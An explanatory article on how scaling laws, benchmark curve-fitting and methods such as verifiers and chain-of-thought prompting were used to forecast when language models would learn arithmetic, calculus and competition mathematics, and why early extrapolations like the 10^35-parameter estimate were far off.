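# Predicting from scaling laws when language models learn arithmetic, calculus and multi-step reasoning

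## What exactly is being predicted, and from what?

A language model is a computer program that uses the words so far to predict the probability of each possible next piece of text. Developers build one by running a large body of writing through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Early models could do little mathematics beyond sums, but later ones could do some algebra, calculus and competition problems. Since 2020, researchers have tried to forecast that progress with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. A forecaster might use such a formula to conclude that a model must be a given size to do high-school algebra reliably, or that somebody will have built such a model by a given year.

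### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often fragments of words. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues put the model's tokens at about 0.7 words on average. Models also differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Several of the models studied in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) have a single token for "147", while another reads numbers one digit at a time. A result about sums in one family of models may therefore not hold for another.

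A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The number of tokens of text it is trained on is usually written D. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens.

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate it. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

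Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the whole text. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about one in seven. No model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

### Two scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities, provided that the other two are not holding the model back:

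- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for compute, with C in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. The trends appealed to forecasters because they were regular. Some of them held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and when Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two more with GPT-3, the results departed from it at most slightly.

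Two years later a group at DeepMind revised the picture. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a single formula in size and data together:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text itself is unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants and found that the original values fit the data poorly, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed.

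For GPT-3, the middle term is 0.06 (from 175 billion parameters) and the last term is 0.25 (from 300 billion tokens), so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. (The re-estimated constants give 2.01.) Most of the improvement still available to GPT-3 would therefore have come from more data. If an extrapolation increases only the parameters and keeps the data at 300 billion tokens, the predicted loss never falls below 1.94.

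The two laws also imply different ways to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would scale both equally, by a little over three times. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. The earlier group had used one fixed schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to and biased the recommendation towards larger models. The later work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. A forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss therefore depends on which law is used, and it is usually lower under the Chinchilla law.

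### From loss to solved problems

Neither law has a term for mathematics. Loss is averaged over every token of ordinary text, and very little of that text is arithmetic. To forecast arithmetic performance, we also need to use a model's loss to predict the share of problems it gets right.

That step is hard because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute. The formula gives losses for the two models that differ by only 0.06, or 0.03 with the re-estimated constants. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

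The same loss can also correspond to different levels of accuracy, depending on the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts solved examples in the model's input before the question, without any further training. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. With the same parameters, and so the same loss, GPT-3 got 4.0% of four-digit addition problems right with no examples, 14.0% with one, and 25.5% in the few-shot setting.

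A full forecast therefore has the form of a chain:

**compute → loss → accuracy on a task → date**

The link from compute to loss is the strongest, but it is imperfect. The constants change with the training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the Chinchilla form to several datasets and finds that the irreducible part of the loss is 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. The form of the equation is also open to challenge, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative with lower extrapolation error in most of its tests. Total compute alone does not determine the loss either, because developers can split it differently between model size and data. GPT-3 and Gopher were both trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. These errors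 are mostly modest, but the next link can magnify them.

Most of the uncertainty comes from predicting accuracy from loss. This requires fitting a curve to the scores of existing models and assuming that it keeps its shape. If all of those models score near zero, there is hardly anything to fit. The result also depends on the prompt, the amount of mathematics in the training text, and the scoring rule. Researchers have developed several methods for this step and disagree about whether some abilities are "emergent", meaning absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolation.

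To turn a required amount of compute into a date, a forecaster has to guess how fast training budgets will grow. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, each order of magnitude takes about 20 months, and an error of three orders of magnitude in the required compute shifts the predicted date by five years. At 2.5-fold growth, the same error shifts it by seven and a half years. These figures assume that training methods don't change. A better method gives higher accuracy for the same compute, so the date comes sooner even if no one builds a larger model.

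### What counts as acquiring a skill

People who say that a model "can do" trigonometry may mean that it scores above chance, that it gets half the problems right, or that it is reliable, which here means getting at least 95% right. These three standards take vastly different amounts of compute to reach.

Suppose a hypothetical skill's accuracy follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 24))), where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. Guessing yields about zero accuracy on free-answer problems, so 5% accuracy is already clearly above chance.

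| Meaning of "acquired" | Accuracy | Training compute | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | 5% | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP | about a ninth |
| Right half the time | 50% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | about 3 times |
| Reliable | 95% | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | about 94 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by nearly three orders of magnitude in compute, and reaching 99% would take nearly seven times as much compute as reaching 95%. Two forecasters who agree on the whole curve could therefore publish dates years apart because they had different rows in mind. The size of the gap depends on the slope. On a curve twice as steep, the 5% and 95% points would be within a factor of 30 of each other. Real curves also need not be symmetrical.

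### The test sets

Most of the forecasts concern four collections of problems. All four count an answer as right or wrong, with no credit for coming close.

The simplest tests are the ten arithmetic tests that Brown and colleagues wrote for GPT-3. Eight cover addition or subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits. One covers two-digit multiplication, and the last combines three single digits, as in 6 + (4 × 8). Each test has 2,000 random problems in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?"

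Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, built the dataset now known as DeepMind Mathematics. A program generates two million training questions of each type, based on the British school curriculum up to age 16 with some further topics added. The questions span eight areas, including algebra, probability and calculus. The calculus questions ask for derivatives of polynomials. For example, if f(x) = 2x + 3 and g(x) = x² − 17, what is the derivative of f(g(x))? The answer is 4x. A model's output counts as correct only if it matches the stored answer character for character.

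The dataset has two kinds of test. Interpolation tests use new questions of the same types and difficulty as the training set, while extrapolation tests use larger numbers, longer lists or more terms. Calculus has no extrapolation test, so a high calculus score shows that a model can differentiate polynomials like those it was trained on, but not how well it would handle harder ones.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with 1,000 set aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? Four times two is eight dozen, eight times twelve is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. The hard part is working out from the story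 which calculations to do and in what order. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so even a model that reasons correctly every time may score slightly below 100%.

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, rated by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Three of the seven subjects are increasingly advanced algebra (Prealgebra, Algebra and Intermediate Algebra); the others are Geometry, Number Theory, Precalculus, and Counting and Probability. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellows in one way, or two different colours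 in six, so the answer is 7. Answers that differ only in notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2, are scored as correct.

Six university students each had an hour to solve 20 MATH problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, losing marks only to arithmetic errors. If "reliable" means 95% accuracy on MATH, a model must therefore outscore that medallist. Hendrycks and colleagues used 40% as the target in their own forecast, whereas Cobbe and colleagues used 80% for GSM8K. On the invented curve above, reaching 80% takes eight times as much compute as reaching 40%, without accounting for the difference between the two sets of problems.

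None of the seven subjects in MATH is devoted to calculus, though its Precalculus part covers trigonometry. Hendrycks and colleagues put integrals, gradients and curl in AMPS, a separate collection of exercises they released for training models. Many forecasts about "calculus" therefore rest on proxies: the polynomial derivatives in the DeepMind set, the Precalculus score, or the MATH average, used as a measure of school mathematics at large. None of these is much help in predicting when a model will be able to integrate by parts.

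## What did the first scaling results and forecasts say about arithmetic and calculus?

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave every size the same ten arithmetic tests. All eight models read 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, with no extra training on sums. The smaller ones did badly throughout. The two largest scored as follows in the few-shot setting:

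| Test | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
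| Three single digits combined | under 10% | 21.3% |

The larger model has about 13.5 times the parameters and, since both were trained on the same text, took about 13.5 times the compute. The Chinchilla formula gives it a loss of 2.00, only 4% below the smaller model's 2.09. The seven smaller models all scored under 10% on eight of the ten tests, so their results gave little reason to expect that the next model would nearly solve three-digit subtraction but not five-digit subtraction.

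Memorized answers probably don't explain GPT-3's scores of 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They looked for only two ways of writing each problem (for additions, with a plus sign or with the word "plus"), so they could have missed some. The wrong answers often left out a carried 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating them.

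Soon after the paper came out, one forum commenter predicted that a model 10 to 100 times larger would almost certainly handle calculus, trigonometry and derivations much as a person does, given a few examples. The commenter argued that GPT-3 had learned to pick up rules from examples, and that calculus is just a more complicated set of rules. A sceptic in the same discussion proposed inventing an operation that resembles arithmetic, showing the model some examples, and comparing its score with its score on real sums. A general rule-learner should do nearly as well on the invented operation, while a model that had absorbed sums from its training text and used the examples mainly to recognise the type of question should do much worse.

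### Training on the problems themselves

Other researchers trained models directly on mathematics. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, worked mostly on images and video but also trained models on problems from the DeepMind Mathematics generator. The loss again followed a smooth curve. For the extrapolation problems, which are harder than those in training, they fitted

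L = 0.28 + (1.1 × 10^4 / N)^0.16

The second term shrinks by 31% with each tenfold increase in size, about twice as fast as the loss on ordinary language in the same paper. But the constant soon makes up most of the loss, so the predicted loss falls only from 0.44 at a billion parameters to 0.36 at a hundred billion.

The constant is uncertain. Henighan and colleagues got 0.14 when they fitted the loss against compute instead of model size, though they warned that one of their training settings may have affected that fit. The difference could greatly affect accuracy. For example, a model with a loss of 0.28 on every token of a five-token answer would give the whole correct answer a probability of 25%, compared with 50% if the loss were 0.14.

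They also compared performance on familiar problems with performance on harder ones. Larger models did better on both, but among models that did equally well on the familiar problems, size made almost no difference to performance on the harder ones. So a small model after long training and a large model after short training should do about equally well on harder problems if they have the same loss on familiar ones.

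For calculus, Lample and Charton had already trained a network to read a function and write out its integral (*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, 2019). They reasoned that integration is partly pattern recognition, since an expression of the form yy′(y² + 1)^(−1/2), for example, suggests that the integral contains √(y² + 1). Their network got over 95% of its test integrals right. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020), it could even integrate some expressions that the commercial program Mathematica could not. But that paper also cites Ernest Davis's verdict that the network was "like the worst possible student in a calculus class", and the network had needed tens of millions of solved examples.

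The score also depended heavily on where the test problems came from. Lample and Charton made forward examples by writing a random function and having a computer-algebra program integrate it. They made backward examples by differentiating a random function, then using the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) recounts that a model trained only on forward examples got 17.2% of the backward ones right. The two sets contain different kinds of expression.

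Forecasting a model trained on mathematics therefore differs from forecasting GPT-3. Henighan and colleagues fitted their curve to loss on the mathematics itself, with as many fresh problems as the generator could supply. With GPT-3, a forecaster also has to guess how much an improvement on general text will improve arithmetic. Lample and Charton's 2019 network could integrate but could not hold a conversation or solve a word problem, so it was poor evidence about when a general language model would learn calculus. But it was far smaller than GPT-3, so it did show that suitable training examples could make up for a large difference in size.

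### Fitting curves to GPT-3's scores

The forum post *Predictions for GPT-N* (2020) plotted GPT-3's scores on 63 tests and subtests against model size, using all eight sizes of the model. The author chose between a straight line and a curve by formal statistical comparison for a few tests and by eye for the rest. About half the tests looked unlikely to gain much from larger models. Scores on several others, including a trivia test, rose in a straight line. The author described the growth in arithmetic scores as exponential and thought that the score on the test combining three single digits might reach 100%.

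There are only eight data points, and on most of the arithmetic tests just the last one is above 10%. An exponential, an S-curve and a sudden step can all fit such data, but they predict very different scores for the next model. One commenter suspected that arithmetic had needed a qualitative breakthrough at some threshold size, and that other tests might have their own thresholds. The author replied that arithmetic only looked like a step because of how the GPT-3 paper had drawn its figure. Another commenter pointed out that accuracy cannot go above 100%, so every one of these curves has to flatten eventually.

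Lukas Finnveden made a more careful attempt in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). The method had four steps:

1. Sort the tests into 11 categories and rescale the scores so that 0% means guessing and 100% means the best achievable score. On a four-option test with a maximum of 100%, for instance, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%.
2. Plot each model's rescaled score against the logarithm of its loss on text held back from training.
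3. Fit a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%), and extend both to lower losses.
4. Use a scaling law to find the parameters, tokens and compute needed to reach each loss.

Plotting accuracy against model size, though simpler, would have distorted the trend. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, which was far more than Kaplan's law recommended for the small ones and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so the line through the points would be too shallow. A forecaster who extended it would underestimate how much a larger model gains when its training data grows too. Plotting against loss avoids this problem if models with the same loss have the same accuracy, however they reached that loss. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption and thought that small deviations on individual tests would average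 out.

Turning loss into compute was awkward because two of Kaplan's formulas contradict each other. The law for compute alone lets the training data grow so slowly that, beyond about a trillion parameters, it predicts a lower loss than the law for size and data together allows. Finnveden used the joint law, which has the form

L = [(a / N)^0.74 + b / D]^0.10

with fitted constants a and b. The cheapest way to lower this loss is to increase the data in proportion to N^0.74. Compute is about 6ND, so it then grows as N^1.74, and ten times the compute pays for 3.8 times the parameters and 2.7 times the data.

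On this basis, Finnveden estimated that near-best scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would cost around $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach those scores within five or six orders of magnitude, before allowing for better software or cheaper hardware. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, where progress usually slows, and thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too pessimistic because they start to bend quite soon.

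Arithmetic did not fit this picture, because its scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. Finnveden therefore extrapolated it only with a sigmoid, not a straight line, and kept it in the overall average. Finnveden explained the sharp rise by suggesting that arithmetic is a narrow task with a trick, and that a model that has found the trick soon gets most of the answers right. Arithmetic also distorted the summary graph in the GPT-3 paper, which averaged scores over tests. Arithmetic supplied ten tests, while the average category had about four and a half, so overall progress seemed to speed up sharply at the end. Most of that acceleration disappeared when each category counted equally.

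A sigmoid is a doubtful tool for such a task because its position depends almost entirely on the one or two models that score above the floor. The research organisation Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* later found that sigmoids predicted performance on broad test suites one order of magnitude ahead with an average error of about 6 percentage points, but steep rises were hard to predict from low-scoring models alone.

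### How later models compared with the curves

In April 2022, Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from PaLM's size and data. PaLM's average score was on the old curve. Finnveden warned against reading too much into this, because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary and two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the curve.

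The Chinchilla paper had come out days earlier, and readers asked how it changed the forecast. One commenter overlaid two of its graphs and concluded that performance needing 10^27 FLOP under Kaplan's law would need only 10^25 under Chinchilla's. Finnveden objected that the original forecast had already assumed faster data growth than those graphs showed. The two papers' losses were also hard to compare because they were measured on different text and possibly with different tokens.

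Finnveden worked around the problem in a further update in May 2023. For each GPT-3 model, Finnveden took the reported loss, used Kaplan's law to find the smallest model size and amount of data that would produce that loss, and put both into the Chinchilla formula. Changing the formula lowered the compute at which average performance was predicted to reach 90% from about 10^28 FLOP to about 5 × 10^26, a factor of 20, with no change in any model's test scores. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that brings the predicted date forward by a little over two years.

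The same update added two newer models. PaLM 2's details came from a press leak, which put it at 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, and its average was again close to the curve. GPT-4's position relied on an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 tests that Finnveden had been using. The deviations on particular tasks were as follows:

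| Model | Above the curve | Close to it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | common sense, reading | completing passages, pronoun puzzles, factual questions |
| GPT-4 | ARC, school science questions | HellaSwag, everyday events | WinoGrande, pronoun puzzles; DROP, reading with arithmetic |

GPT-4's average was also about on the curve, or slightly under it after allowing for improved training. None of this tested the arithmetic forecast directly. DROP comes closest, with questions such as finding the difference between a painting's sale price and its estimated price. GPT-4's shortfall there could have come from the reading as easily as from the subtraction, and a single test is noisy. The curves predicted an average over language tasks well, but that is weak evidence that they can predict any one skill, especially arithmetic, which had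 been an outlier from the start.

### The 400-trillion-parameter estimate

Forecasts for multiplication were rougher. In the 2021 forum thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a commenter estimated that a model would need about 400 trillion parameters to multiply five-digit numbers reliably. The commenter started from two observations about GPT-3. Its accuracy on two-digit multiplication had roughly tripled, from 10% to 30%, between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Its accuracy on subtraction fell from nearly 100% with two-digit numbers to about 10% with five-digit numbers.

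The commenter then assumed that every further increase of the same proportion would triple accuracy again. One such step takes two-digit multiplication from 30% to about 90%. If multiplication gets harder with length at the same rate as subtraction, the same model should get about 10% of five-digit multiplications right. A second step raises that to 30%, and a third to 90%. Each step multiplies the parameters by about 13.5, so the answer is

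175 billion × 13.5³ ≈ 430 trillion

The tripling comes from only two models and one task. Between the same two models, three-digit addition improved at least eightfold. The comparison with subtraction is also weak because going from two digits to five increases the columns in subtraction from two to five, but increases the single-digit products in long multiplication from four to 25, which must then be added up. The gap between short and long problems may therefore be wider for multiplication, which would make the estimate too low.

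The parameter count also doesn't determine how much compute training would take. A model of this size would need about 8 × 10^26 FLOP if trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. With the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla work suggests, it would need about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 28,000 times as much. If training compute grew fourfold a year, going from the first figure to the second would take more than seven years.

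The estimate also assumes that only size changes, and others in the thread objected to this at once. One noted that a new architecture or a new way of splitting numbers into tokens could drastically improve multiplication, and another that developers could easily generate correct multiplications to train on. The thread also included a one-dollar bet at even odds that "GPT-7" would do the multiplication needed for a tax return with 90% accuracy. The objections were sound, because models learned to do such multiplications by writing out the steps, long before anyone had built a model with 400 trillion parameters.

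### Hidden digits

GPT-3 inherited its tokens from GPT-2, whose developers gave each common string of characters its own token. According to a count in the same thread, 819 of the numbers from 0 to 1,000 have their own token, but only 88 from 1,001 to 10,000 do, and five from 10,001 to 200,000. A second set of tokens, for numbers that follow a space, covers 505 of the numbers up to 1,000.

Most three-digit numbers therefore reach the model as a single symbol. The tokens for 256 and 257 don't show that the numbers are neighbours, so the model has to learn from the surrounding text that one ends in 6 and the other in 7. If it saw each digit separately, it would need to learn 100 combinations of two digits and how to carry. With 819 number tokens, there are about 670,000 possible pairs, most of which rarely appear in ordinary writing. Longer numbers are split into pieces, and if one splits after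 two digits and the other after three, their columns don't line up.

GPT-3's scores are consistent with this. It did well at adding numbers of up to three digits, most of which fit in one token, but its accuracy fell sharply at four digits. Four-digit sums are also rarer in ordinary text and need more carrying, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop comes from the tokens.

In a comment on *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tokens explained the whole pattern. The sums themselves were easy, in Branwen's view, and the flat part of the curve was the time it took a model to decode its own number tokens. Branwen predicted that if models read digits one at a time, their accuracy would rise much more smoothly with size, and much smaller ones would match GPT-3.

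Later experiments support the view that tokens matter, though splitting numbers into digits was not always enough. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained models on addition with the numbers written in different ways. The models failed to learn five-digit addition with ordinary tokens and struggled when the digits were separated. When the researchers also labelled each digit with its place value, writing 32 as "3 10e1 2", the models learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits. In *Tokenization Counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which split long numbers into groups of three from the left. Adding commas made the groups start from the right, so the columns lined up, and accuracy rose considerably. The benefit was smaller in larger models, which suggests that size can partly make up for awkward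 tokens.

Neither experiment retrained a GPT-3-like family on single digits, so neither directly tested Branwen's prediction of a smoother curve. A smoother curve would not have established the cause, because giving partial credit for GPT-3's answers also smooths the curve.

### Would a larger model learn the rule for addition?

Even with well-chosen tokens, a model might learn the sums it has practised without learning a method that works at any length. Another forum commenter described two views of what more scale would do. Under "weak scaling", larger models get better at interpolating between examples they have seen. GPT-4 would then almost always carry correctly in three-digit addition and do fairly well with five digits, but would still often fail when a carry runs across several columns, as in 48,764 + 51,236, where every column produces a carry and missing one makes the answer wrong.

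Under "strong scaling", a large enough model would find the general method, because that eventually becomes the best way to predict text containing sums. On this view, by GPT-5 or so, a model could add 15-digit numbers even if its developers had removed every addition with ten or more digits from the training text. The commenter thought weak scaling was more likely for many kinds of task.

The early evidence suggested that scaling helped only weakly. Henighan and colleagues found that larger models did no better on harder problems than their performance on familiar ones would suggest. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that models trained on addition did not learn a rule that worked for numbers longer than those in training, however many parameters or examples they used. Both teams tested models that had to answer without first writing out the working.

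## Why did extrapolation say competition mathematics needed 10^35 parameters?

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in March 2021, they drew a straight line through the scores of a few models and extended it to estimate that a language model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, nearly 10^24 times the size of GPT-3. Fifteen months later, a Google model with 62 billion parameters scored 43%, and a 540-billion-parameter version scored 50%. Later in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used the same method to estimate that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80% on GSM8K's word problems. By the end of 2023, a pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters each had passed that score.

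### Rebuilding the 10^35 figure

The extrapolation is log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on their AMPS exercises, then fine-tuned them by continuing the training on MATH's own smaller, specialised set of training problems. The four models scored 5.4% (0.1 billion parameters), 6.2% (0.3 billion), 6.4% (0.7 billion) and 6.9% (1.5 billion).

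The first and last of those scores are enough to reproduce the estimate. The steps below are a reconstruction, not the paper's own working:

1. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a factor of 15, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points, which is 1.28 points per order of magnitude.
2. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points. At 1.28 points each, that is 26 orders of magnitude.
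3. Multiplying 1.5 × 10^9 parameters by 10^26 gives about 10^35.

The data span barely more than one order of magnitude in size, and the line runs on for 26. A tiny change in the slope therefore moves the answer enormously. The standard error of a score of 6.9% on 5,000 problems is about 0.36 points, so a half-point change (25 problems) is only about 1.4 standard errors. Other reasonable choices about which models to use and which curve to draw matter just as much:

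| Version of the calculation | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|
| Line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 | 10^35 |
| Best-fitting line through all four GPT-2 models | 10^36 |
| Largest GPT-2 scores 7.4% instead of 6.9% | 10^28 |
| Largest GPT-2 scores 6.4% instead of 6.9% | 10^49 |
| Line through two few-shot GPT-3 models (3.0% at 13 billion, 5.2% at 175 billion) | 10^29 |
| Sigmoid through the smallest and largest GPT-2 | 10^19 |

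The sigmoid gives a much lower figure because it is shallow near the bottom and steeper in the middle, whereas the straight line keeps the shallow slope all the way up. The GPT-2 scores give no reason to prefer either one. The sigmoid's estimate was still too high by more than eight orders of magnitude.

These scores were also an uncertain measure of mathematical ability. The largest GPT-2 got 8.8% in Precalculus and 6.2% in Algebra, although Precalculus is harder for people. The models may have got some answers right by guessing common values, in which case the slope partly reflects better guessing. Even when Hendrycks and colleagues showed the 0.7-billion-parameter model a complete worked solution with only the final answer removed, it gave the right answer only about 40% of the time.

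### The 10^16 estimate, and verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 7,500 worked solutions in GSM8K's training set and gave them a calculator for the arithmetic. Their extrapolation, which they called naive, is also easy to reconstruct. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6%, and *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists the 175-billion-parameter model at 35%. That is a gain of 9.8 points per order of magnitude in parameters. At that rate, the remaining 45 points to 80% take another 4.6 orders of magnitude, which gives about 7 × 10^15 parameters.

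This estimate is much less sensitive to noise than the one for MATH, because the slope is nearly eight times steeper and the line is extended much less far. If the larger model had scored two points more or less, the estimate would have moved only to 10^15 or 6 × 10^16 parameters. So statistical noise cannot explain why a model millions of times smaller eventually reached 80%. The extrapolation applied only to models that were fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and wrote one solution per question, and researchers soon found better methods.

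Cobbe and colleagues proposed one of them in the same paper. A solution written one token at a time cannot recover from an early mistake, because the model carries on from whatever it has already written. But if the model writes many solutions, some may avoid the mistake, and a second model can try to pick one of those. They called the second model a verifier and built it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the worked solutions, but only for two passes through the data. After that its solutions become too alike.
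2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

To answer a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system submits the one that the verifier scores highest. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, as large a gain as making the model about 30 times larger. The verifier raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 35% to 55%. On the fine-tuning line, reaching 55% without a verifier would take about 19 trillion parameters, roughly 100 times as many. OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a sample of the problems on which the system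 scored 55%.

The verifier also changed the slope. A line through the two scores obtained with the verifier, roughly 35% and 55%, reaches 80% at about 10^13 parameters instead of 10^16. This requires generating a hundred solutions for every question. The 6-billion-parameter system improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

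### Writing out the steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer a word problem immediately, it must do all the reasoning within the few tokens of the answer. Writing out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought, lets it work on one step at a time, because each result becomes part of the input for later tokens. Longer problems also get more computation, since their steps take more tokens to write out.

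*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model needs no extra training to write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt contained eight solved problems, as in ordinary few-shot prompting, but each included the reasoning as well as the answer. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. After examples that contained only answers, the model replied 27. After examples with reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

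Prompting with worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K. On single-step problems it made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% without worked examples, by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither method changed the models' parameters, so the models had already been capable of much more than their earlier scores suggested.

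Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from writing down the equation, having more tokens to compute with, or recalling relevant facts. Writing only the equation helped little on GSM8K, because most of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation. Writing a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave the model more tokens without any reasoning, did no better than answering directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, though it should have if the reasoning merely helped the model recall relevant facts. The benefit seems to come from working through the steps in order and in words.

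The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than when they answered directly. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same thing a year earlier, when their largest GPT-2's accuracy on MATH fell from 6.9% to 5.3% if it wrote a full solution before answering. They suspected that each wrong step caused more errors in the rest of the solution.

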